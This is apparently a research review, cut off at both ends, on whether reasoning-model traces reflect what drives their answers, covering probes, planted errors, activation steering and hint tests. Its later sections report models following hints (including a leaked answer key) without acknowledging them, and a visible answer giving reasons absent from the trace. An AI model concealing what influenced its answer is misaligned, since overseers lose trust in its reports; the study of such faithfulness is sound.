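Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't hold its answer at every token. For example, the information may be present at the end of a sentence that compares two options and absent a few words later. So "the probe is 95% confident at step 10" describes everything up to step 10, not the model's state at one moment.

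They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored about 28%, and took this as evidence that their probe wasn't working out the answers itself. This control is weaker than it sounds, because even a powerful probe couldn't learn to predict answers to new questions from random labels. A better reason to accept their conclusion is that such a simple probe is very unlikely to be able to answer exam questions.

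To measure how performative the traces were, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against position in the trace, fitted smooth curves, and averaged the difference between their slopes:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of judge accuracy|.

They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe:

| Model and benchmark | Probe and judge | Forced answer and judge |
|---|---|---|
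| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the hard and easy questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, which scores about half as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

A score can also be near zero when the text reveals less than the model's internal state does. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% over a trace while the judge's rises from 30% to 60%. The slopes are equal, so performativity is zero, even though the probe is 30 points more accurate throughout.

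The early-stopping results suggest that this matters in practice. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. If half the text on the hard questions was dispensable, those traces can't have been as free of performative reasoning as 0.012 implies. (The GPQA test set had only 157 questions, so losing 3% of the accuracy means at most five more wrong answers.)

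The answer was available earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for one with 32 billion parameters and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. A larger model probably has memorized more of the answers and has less to work out. But the smaller models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so they differ from it in training as well as size, and probe training was unstable for two of them. The judge's accuracy also caught up with the probe's faster on the full model than on the smaller ones.

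Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that difficulty mattered less than which model wrote the trace. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single rise in confidence. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Hedging and rechecking were common after that point. However, they excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, where performative reasoning should be most common, so the two findings could both be right.

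### Whether an objection is a sign of uncertainty

If a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider" when a probe already predicts the model's answer with near certainty, the written doubt appears not to reflect the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues had their judge mark *inflection points*, which include backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then split DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces into 215 high-confidence traces, where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, and 307 others.

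| Inflection points per 100 steps | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5.3 | 9.6 |

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. They show about twice as many inflection points per step in the less confident traces, a moderate difference. Together with DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps, they imply that the less confident traces contained roughly 72% of all steps and 85% of the inflection points, so an inflection point is only somewhat more likely than an average step to come from a less confident trace. A trace can also count as less confident without any large shift, for instance if the probe starts at 70% and climbs steadily.

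The evidence is even weaker for individual steps. The researchers looked for *probe shifts*, where the probability of the leading answer changed by at least 20 points from one step to the next, and checked whether inflection points occurred within ten steps. Reconsiderations were about twice as common after a probe shift in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, but not in its GPQA-Diamond traces. For GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed more likely to come before the shifts than after them. These patterns varied substantially with the window and the threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable local relationship between inflection points and probe shifts.

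An analyst shouldn't read "Wait" at step 30 as a sign that the model became unsure at that step. A high rate of objections over a whole trace is better evidence of uncertainty, but only when compared with other traces from the same model. GPT-OSS produced more inflection points per step when confident than DeepSeek-R1 did when less confident, so the same rate can reflect different levels of confidence in different models.

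Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a similar mixture. In three 32-billion-parameter models, 84–89% of traces proposed only one answer, but the models proposed it between five and nine times on average before stopping. After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The rating had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model then stopped. (The highest possible value was about 0.59, because most proposals aren't the last.)

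Yet steering the models' activations towards lower stated confidence raised the probability of a word like "Wait" coming next, and steering them towards higher confidence lowered it, by 22 to 42 percentage points. Confidence therefore seems to be one cause of objections, but a model may also object out of habit.

### When the selection guarantees the result

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* makes a stronger claim about text written after a model has internally committed to an answer. It mainly uses the *logit lens*, which converts the network's internal activations directly into probabilities for the next token. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct answer after each step and treated anything above 0.3 as commitment. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal commitment and the written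 text matched on 61.9% of steps.

The paper calls a mismatched step *confabulated* if the probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.02. The committed answer never changed during any of the 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces. The researchers argue that real checking would have changed the answer at least occasionally, so the model was probably just continuing the text without checking anything.

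But the definition excludes revisions, because a step that overturned the answer would have moved the probability by much more than 0.02. Even together, the flagged steps could hardly have changed the result. The average probability at these steps was 0.85, and each trace had 5.4 of them on average. At less than 0.02 each, they could lower the probability by only about 0.11 in total, to 0.74, which is still far above 0.3.

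Another problem is that the measure tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it might show no commitment when the model is committed to a wrong answer.

The paper also reports tests that don't depend on this argument. In one, the researchers cut traces at a flagged step and made the model answer from there. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The choice of step partly explains these gains too, because the researchers cut at the flagged step where the correct answer had the highest probability. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, cutting at a flagged step gave no higher accuracy than cutting at a neighbouring one.

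In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the text of a flagged step with text from an unrelated trace and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It fell by about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step instead. So the flagged steps seem to matter less than others, at least once the trace is complete.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer stated in it. But while writing the chain, the model had the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the cases it eventually got right. Corrupting a finished trace can therefore make a step look unnecessary even if the model needed it when writing the trace.

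### Planted errors on easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, largely avoid this problem by making the model finish the reasoning itself. They took traces that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, they counted the error as having spread.

Errors spread more often on the benchmarks where Gemma-2-9B was less accurate. They spread in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school mathematics), where the model's ordinary accuracy was 86.5%, in 22.3% on MMLU, where it was 74.8%, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), where it was 57.9%.

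This comparison had a confound, because the GSM8K errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were mainly false statements. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds of error on an easy task and a hard one:

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both kinds spread more on the harder task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error. But on multistep arithmetic, the kind of error made a difference of 46 points. The variation among MMLU subjects is better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the format and the kind of planted error stayed the same. Errors spread in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

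The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of cases labelled as spreading errors and judged that 40% of those from this benchmark were mislabelled because the model had ignored the error. Most of these mistakes occurred because the automatic scoring had misread the final answer. In a random sample, the two people judged that the model spread the error in 24% of cases from BIG-Bench Hard, still more than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on GSM8K.

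A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, was much more resistant. Errors spread in 5.1% of its continuations on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. These rates don't follow its accuracy, which was lower on GSM8K than on MMLU. However, the researchers kept only its longer traces, which may have distorted the comparison.

A model may correct a wrong number internally without writing the correction, so an error that doesn't spread doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect. Jia and Mu tried to separate ignored errors from corrected ones, but the share their judge classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the prompt.

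Their results still fit well with those of Boppana and colleagues. On an easy question, a model often has the answer available before it writes much, and a mistake in the text rarely changes that answer. On a hard question, the model depends more on what it has written. The two studies measure different things, though. Planted errors can show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text matches the model's internal state.

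### A probe at 95% and fifty steps of hesitation

Suppose a model writes 62 steps on a question with four options. By step 10, a probe gives B a probability of 95%, and it stays there. The text goes on comparing B with C until step 60, and the model then answers B. This looks performative, but an analyst would need to rule out several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
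|---|---|
| The probe is overconfident. | Use new questions of the same kind, and check that options it rates at 95% become the final answer about 95% of the time. |
| The probe is detecting the option the model is about to name. | See whether B stays at 95% just before the model writes "C". |
| The answer is readable, but the model isn't using it. | Force an answer after step 10, using at least two wordings. |
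| The model favours B but could still change its mind. | Generate 50 rollouts from step 10 and count how many end in B. |
| The hesitation is a real check that B passed. | Plant an error before step 11 that points to C, and see whether the model recovers. |
| The text had already revealed B. | Give the first ten steps to a second judge with less cautious instructions. |
| The doubts concern something other than the choice of B. | Identify the claim that each objection disputes. |

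Suppose 49 of 50 rollouts end in B. If the forced answers also put B at about 95% under both wordings, the case for performative reasoning is strong. If the forced answers split evenly between B and C, the model needs to write the later steps to reach B reliably, and the probe has predicted the final answer before the model settled on it.

If the model usually recovers from the planted error between steps 11 and 60, those steps include a real check. If it never recovers, the hesitation probably didn't affect the choice of B. It could still affect something else, such as how the model explains its answer or responds to a follow-up question.

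## Testing whether dialogue-like reasoning improves accuracy

Resampling and planted errors test one step at a time. Kim and colleagues claim more broadly that reasoning models are more accurate partly because their reasoning resembles a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write more conversational traces than their instruction-tuned counterparts and get more answers right. But their training changed many things at once, and it could have made them more accurate and more conversational without one causing the other.

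### What the correlation leaves open

Within one model, the correlation can even be negative. Yan and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. The larger the share of reflection in its traces, the less often it was right. Question difficulty could explain this even if reflection did no harm, because hard questions make a model both reflect more and fail more. To separate the effect of reflection from that of difficulty, researchers have to vary the amount of reflection on the same question.

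Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides the reasoning models' accuracy advantage into pathways. They attribute more than 20% of it to conversational behaviours and Bales's roles, but the coefficients are an odd fit for a theory of debate. After adjusting for length, each perspective shift or conflict went with a 0.6-point *lower* chance of a correct answer, and each answered question with a 0.9-point higher one. The largest benefit, 2 points each, came with the positive roles, which are mostly agreement. A model that has just found the answer is likely to write something like "Yes, that works", so some of this agreement may be a result of success. (The supplement is also inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1's direct effect on accuracy, which is 0.06 in the text and 0.253 in the table.)

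### Choosing a feature to steer

Steering avoids this problem by changing the model's activations while it works on the same puzzles. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the direction in which to push the activations.

At layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the activation for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each number plays a part in many unrelated things, so looking at them one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list as a sum:

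h ≈ b + f(1) d(1) + f(2) d(2) + ... + f(32,768) d(32,768).

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction for the current token, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A direction and its strength together form a *feature*. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is active to find out what it responds to.

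Kim and colleagues sampled about 50 passages for each feature from a general collection of text. A judge model decided whether each passage was conversational, and a feature's *conversation ratio* is the share of its passages that were. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that were usually active within the first four tokens of a sentence. They then chose feature 30939, which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment", because research on human conversation links surprise to changes of perspective. The feature is active on words like "Oh!", and its ratio of 65.7% puts it in the 99th percentile.

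They then added the feature's direction to the activation at every token:

h'(t) = h(t) + s d(30939),

where *s* is the steering strength. A negative strength pushes the activation the opposite way. They tried strengths from -15 to 15 and dropped the two extremes, which lowered accuracy.

### Twice as many puzzles solved

The test used 1,024 Countdown puzzles. The table shows accuracy and how much the average count of each behaviour per trace changed compared with no steering. The first four changes are adjusted for trace length, and the last four are simple differences.

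| | Strength -10 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (27.1% without steering) | 23.8% | 54.8% |
| Question and answer | -0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shift | -0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | -1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | -0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | -2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | -1.14 | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | -0.17 | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | -0.35 | +0.81 |

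This is good evidence that steering in this direction made this model better at Countdown and its text more conversational, but it doesn't show that the conversation caused the improvement. Negative steering removed a good deal of conversational text and lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the conversation the model wrote without steering can't have been helping much.

The steered model may have done better simply because it tried more combinations. In the published example, the task is to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model writes about 120 words, invents extra numbers and gives a wrong answer. With positive steering, the model writes more than 600 words, not counting a part of the trace omitted from the page, and eventually finds (46 + 54) + (52 - 77).

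A model can solve more Countdown puzzles by making more attempts at each one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, three attempts would solve 27.1% of puzzles (1 - 0.9³ = 0.271), and between seven and eight would solve 54.8%. The 10% is an assumption, but the steered traces did contain 5.8 more verifications on average, and the judge's instructions define verification as comparing a result with the target. Four or five extra attempts could therefore account for the whole gain from 27.1% to 54.8%, whatever style the model wrote them in.

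The unsteered trace is short enough to be a little suspicious. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the same model averaged about 1,600 reasoning tokens on school mathematics problems. If the published example is typical, something about the Countdown prompt may have shortened the model's reasoning, and steering may have restored its normal behaviour.

Scoring adds some uncertainty too, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether each final answer matched the target. A short program could have checked this exactly, along with whether the answer used each number once.

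### Random features as a control

To test whether pushing the activations in any direction would have helped, Kim and colleagues sampled 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features and steered the model with each one on 16 random puzzles. On average, the conversational features raised accuracy by 4.17 points more than the non-conversational ones, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.8. Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than either group.

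So the choice of direction matters, but the two groups differed in more than how conversational they were. Features in the conversational group also had to be active near the start of a sentence, while the others only had to have a below-average conversation ratio. Features active at the start of a sentence may affect whether the model begins a new idea, which could explain the 4.17 points. A fairer control would apply the same position rule to both groups.

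The difference is also much smaller than the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939, so most of that gain must come from something more specific than being conversational.

### What the mediation model assumes

Kim and colleagues used mediation analysis to ask how much of the gain came through the four cognitive behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. With a single behaviour M, the method fits two equations:

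M = i + aX + error

accuracy = j + c'X + bM + error.

X is 1 for a steered trace and 0 for an unsteered one, and i and j are constants. Steering changes the behaviour by *a*, and each unit of the behaviour changes accuracy by *b*, so the indirect effect is *ab*. The direct effect, *c'*, is the rest of steering's effect on accuracy. The estimated direct effect was 0.228 and the estimated indirect effect was 0.066, or about 22% of the total of 0.294.

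The researchers controlled the steering, so *a* and the total effect have a causal interpretation, but *b* is still a correlation because they didn't separately control the number of checks. Interpreting *b* causally requires assuming that nothing else affects both the behaviours and accuracy, and the number of attempts very likely affects both. A trace with more attempts has more chances to succeed and contains more comparisons with the target, even if writing out those comparisons doesn't help. Success can also affect the behaviours. A model usually stops soon after finding a solution, so failed searches can contain more checks than successful ones. These two problems bias *b* in opposite directions, and the published figures aren't enough to determine which bias is larger.

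The direct effect covers every route that doesn't pass through the four measured behaviours, including longer traces and more attempts, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of conversation. Kim and colleagues interpret it as more effective exploration of possible solutions, but conversational behaviours weren't among the mediators, so the analysis can't show that they accounted for any of the gain.

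### Features that respond to cue words

A feature can seem to represent reasoning when it mostly responds to words that accompany reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

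For the remaining features, a language model tried to write counterexamples. It produced text that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate them. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, since a feature had to stay active however the reasoning was worded.

Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why this might happen. They treat the activation for a piece of reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a part that varies with the wording and spreads over many directions. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty shrinks the strength of every direction by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero, so the autoencoder keeps the cue but loses most of the reasoning. If the fixed amount is 0.2, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy (the square of its size). If the varying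 part also has a total size of 1 but spreads over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1, and their formula implies that at most about 5% of the varying part's energy survives.

They didn't test feature 30939, which Kim and colleagues selected differently, from ordinary text. But the feature is described as representing a discourse marker. Steering it may simply make the model write words like "Wait" or "Oh" more often, and these words may prompt the model to try another approach. An experimenter could test this by steering the model while blocking a list of marker words. If accuracy still doubled, the feature would have to do more than trigger those words.

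### More reflection on other tasks

The steering result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. Yan and colleagues steered the same model on mathematics problems with a different direction. To compute it, they subtracted the model's average activation at the start of ordinary steps from its average at the start of reflective steps. They then added a multiple of this difference at the start of each new step.

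Increasing reflection this way raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.1% to 90.3% and more than doubled the number of tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.9% with 50% more tokens. These tasks left less room for improvement than Countdown, so it's fairer to compare the share of failures that steering removed, which was about 2% on GSM8K, 7% on MATH-500 and 38% on Countdown. Extra reflection seems to help most where success depends on trying many candidates, though the two studies also used different steering directions.

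Reducing reflection often lowered accuracy only slightly. QwQ-32B used 32% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 0.1 points of accuracy, and it used 21% fewer on MATH-500 and lost 0.3 points. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model had larger drops of 1.8 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MATH-500. Much of a stronger model's reflective text may therefore be unnecessary on problems like these.

Results from a distilled model may also not apply to DeepSeek-R1 itself. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models towards the behaviours of their reasoning versions and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two this closed. It closed far more of the gap for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning than for distilled ones, and essentially none for the two smallest distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers infer that distillation gives a model new mechanisms,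 while reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use the ones it has. If they are right, the same conversational text could come from different mechanisms in the two kinds of model.

### Rewarding accuracy alone

Kim and colleagues also trained a model, to see whether conversational behaviour would appear without a reward for it. They started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction tuning, and gave it 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. The reward was

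R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format,

with accuracy and format each scored as 0 or 1.

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question and answer increased first, followed by conflicts and perspective shifts. Perspective shifts peaked around step 160, then declined. Reconciliation barely increased.

The experiment is evidence that rewarding correct answers can make a model write more conversationally. It doesn't show that the conversational writing improved accuracy, because the model was also learning to search, and a written search triggers many of the same labels as conversation. Conversational text also doesn't guarantee success. In the trace that Kim and colleagues use to illustrate two emerging personas, the model tries a series of sums that fail, then writes that the puzzle might be impossible.

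### Dialogues against monologues

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether dialogue-like reasoning improves accuracy. They had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct write 600 correct dialogues with two, three or four speakers, and monologues that correctly solved the same problems. They fine-tuned small models on either 500 dialogues or 500 monologues, keeping 100 for validation, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both groups.

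| Model and step of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

In Qwen, the two versions later converged, so dialogue sped up learning without raising final accuracy. The main text nevertheless describes higher final accuracy as a general effect of dialogue. Only the Llama results support that, and two small models aren't enough to show which outcome is more typical.

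The dialogues and monologues had the same problems and final answers, but different reasoning. One pair of examples uses the puzzle from the constructed trace. In the dialogue, the speakers reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The monologue goes straight from 5 to 8 to 32 and checks the result. Another pair of examples is about two numbers with a given common divisor. In the dialogue, one speaker wrongly rules out the pair of numbers that leads to the answer, and the other speaker objects. The monologue never makes this mistake.

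The prompts encouraged this difference. The dialogue prompt told the model that disagreements can help and warned against too much politeness, while the monologue prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model fine-tuned on the dialogues was therefore trained on more examples of failing and recovering, which Countdown requires.

Length is another possible explanation. Kim and colleagues mention comparable lengths only for Llama, where they merged the speakers' turns into a single block. Merging turns doesn't remove the extra reasoning in them, and in all three full pairs of examples in the supplement, the dialogue is longer. (None of those three problems is a Countdown puzzle, although the methods section describes the data as Countdown problems.)

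The experiment supports the conclusion that these dialogues were a better starting point than these monologues, at least early in training. But it can't show whether the advantage came from having several speakers, from the mistakes and corrections, or from the amount of text.

In another test, models fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues learned to classify political claims as true, half true or false. They improved faster at first than models with no fine-tuning. The test did not include models fine-tuned on monologues, so the benefit could come from fine-tuning on any worked solutions.

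### Explicit dialogue in a larger model

Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B and a Qwen2.5 base model of the same size reason as an open dialogue. In an example from the version that started as the base model, each question gets its own setting, such as a "Quantum Café", and a cast of characters who discuss the problem until they agree. The version that started as QwQ-32B also has characters, but their individual turns still read more like monologues. The researchers compared this QwQ-32B version with the original on single questions and on prompts that joined up to ten questions together:

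| Benchmark | Original, one question | Dialogue, one question | Original, ten questions | Dialogue, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.9% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

The dialogue version did slightly worse on single questions, which most benchmarks use, and better when it had to keep ten separate problems in order. In some failures, the original model drifted between questions or answered only the first. If the dialogue version gives each question its own characters, that may help keep the problems apart, but a plain heading might do the same. The dialogue version also had extra reinforcement learning, which may explain some of its advantage. Testing a version of QwQ-32B with the same extra training but no dialogue would show whether it does.

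The two research groups also describe QwQ-32B in opposite ways. Kim and colleagues treat it as highly conversational, partly because it interrupts itself so often, while Shu and colleagues call it a monologue model and regard its repeated "Wait..." as a loss of focus. Whether dialogue helps QwQ-32B therefore depends on whether its ordinary traces already count as dialogue.

Shu and colleagues also cite a comparison by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which structured formats such as self-debate helped mainly smaller models and could make larger ones worse. This is another reason not to assume that the results from 3-billion-parameter models apply to much larger ones.

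### Separating the speakers from the mistakes

A better training experiment would vary the number of speakers and the presence of mistakes independently:

| | No failed attempts | Failed attempts and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | A | B |
| Several speakers | C | D |

Kim and colleagues compared sets similar to A and D. An experimenter could make B by removing the characters and turns from the dialogues in D, while keeping every calculation, mistake and correction in the same order. C would contain dialogues in which the speakers cooperate without making mistakes. All four sets should have the same total number of tokens, and each should be used in several training runs, because small models can learn at quite different speeds from one run to the next.

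If B worked as well as D, the benefit would come from seeing mistakes and corrections, and several speakers would be unnecessary. If D clearly beat B and C beat A, that would be much stronger evidence that dialogue itself helps. If D beat B but C did no better than A, several speakers would help only when there was a mistake for one of them to correct.

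## Testing whether the trace reports what influenced the answer

To find out whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer, researchers change the prompt, let the model write its own reasoning, and compare more than one response. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, shows only when someone compares the answers the model gives to users who ask the same question but hold different opinions, because each response can look coherent by itself.

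### The hint test

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer. This is the baseline run.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Judge whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of the kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

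Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations rarely mentioned the features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

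In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Five of the hints were text, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the traces acknowledged them. Each hint had 5,976 runs:

| What the hint tells the model | Answers that moved to the hint | Share of runs | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 54% | 79.4% |
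| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 47% | 77.7% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 34% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 11% | 35.5% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. By model, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the 39% from 2025. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The first could matter a lot, because the hint about unauthorised access, for example, included an explicit instruction to use the information, so a model that mentions it may simply be following the prompt.

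Young concludes that a model's family and training predict acknowledgement better than its size. Size did explain very little, but the evidence about families is limited because the study tested only twelve models from nine families. Models from the same family also differed widely, with the two OLMo models scoring 81.0% and 56.9%.

All of these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, tests with wrong hints will overstate how often traces report influences in ordinary use, where most influences are presumably helpful.

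### Answers that would have moved anyway

Step 3 assumes that the hint caused the change. But a model's answer can vary randomly between runs, and some of those changes will match the hinted option by chance. Setting the temperature to zero, as Young did, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because even a small change to a prompt can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

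The study's sixth hint gives a rough guide to how often this happens. It added no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list, and answers changed to the target in 186 runs, or 3.1%. If the same number would have changed by chance under each of the other hints, chance would account for only 6% of the changes for the hint about unauthorised access, but 29% for the hint about an earlier conversation. If none of that 29% mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be 50% instead of 35.5%.

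A trace isn't misleading if it leaves out a hint that had no influence, so part of the low score for the earlier-conversation hint may come from the selection rather than the models. Running each question many times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of the hint's effect, but it still couldn't show which individual answers the hint changed.

### The trace and the visible answer

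A hint can appear in the trace and be missing from the answer the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and the visible answers separately for keywords related to each hint, in 10,506 cases from the same experiment:

| Where the keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

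The 55.4% is literally a divergence between what models reason and what they tell the user, as Young describes it, but much of it comes from how short the answers were. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and in most of the high-divergence cases that Young read, the visible answer was a single letter. An answer of "B" omits all reasoning, including any mention of the hint. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its visible answers, but it usually gave no reasons there.

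The keywords are also broad. They include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. A trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to match than a one-line answer.

The cases where the visible answer does give reasons are more worrying. In one question about diabetic patients with catheters, the hint favoured the option that these patients' catheters are less likely to become encrusted. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its visible answer then argued for the hinted option on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals. According to Young, this argument appears nowhere in the trace. Young read just over 60 cases and gives no rate for this kind, so it isn't clear how common it is.

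Analysts should judge the trace and the visible answer separately. A hint test is harder to interpret on a hosted model that returns only summaries, because the summariser may have dropped a mention of the hint from the raw trace.

### Three classifiers and three rates

The judgement in step 4 turns out to matter as much as the choice of model. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases with text hints:

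- *Keyword rules:* 38 search patterns. A trace that matches one for the relevant hint counts as acknowledging it.
- *Rules and panel:* the same rules, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the traces with no match.
- *Sonnet:* Claude Sonnet 4 judges every trace.

| | Keyword rules | Rules and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
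| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the twelve models with the rules and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90), so they may agree fairly well or hardly at all.

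(The 74.4% needs some caution. Young also gives the keyword rules' results for each kind of hint, and those figures average out at about 82% when weighted by the number of cases. The results for the other two classifiers don't have this problem.)

The classifiers disagreed most about the professor's opinion:

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
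| Rules and panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

They agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. But the rules and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.2% of the cases and Sonnet in 53.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.565 - 0.537) / (1 - 0.537), or about 0.06. For the hint about the grader, kappa was 0.42.

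### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

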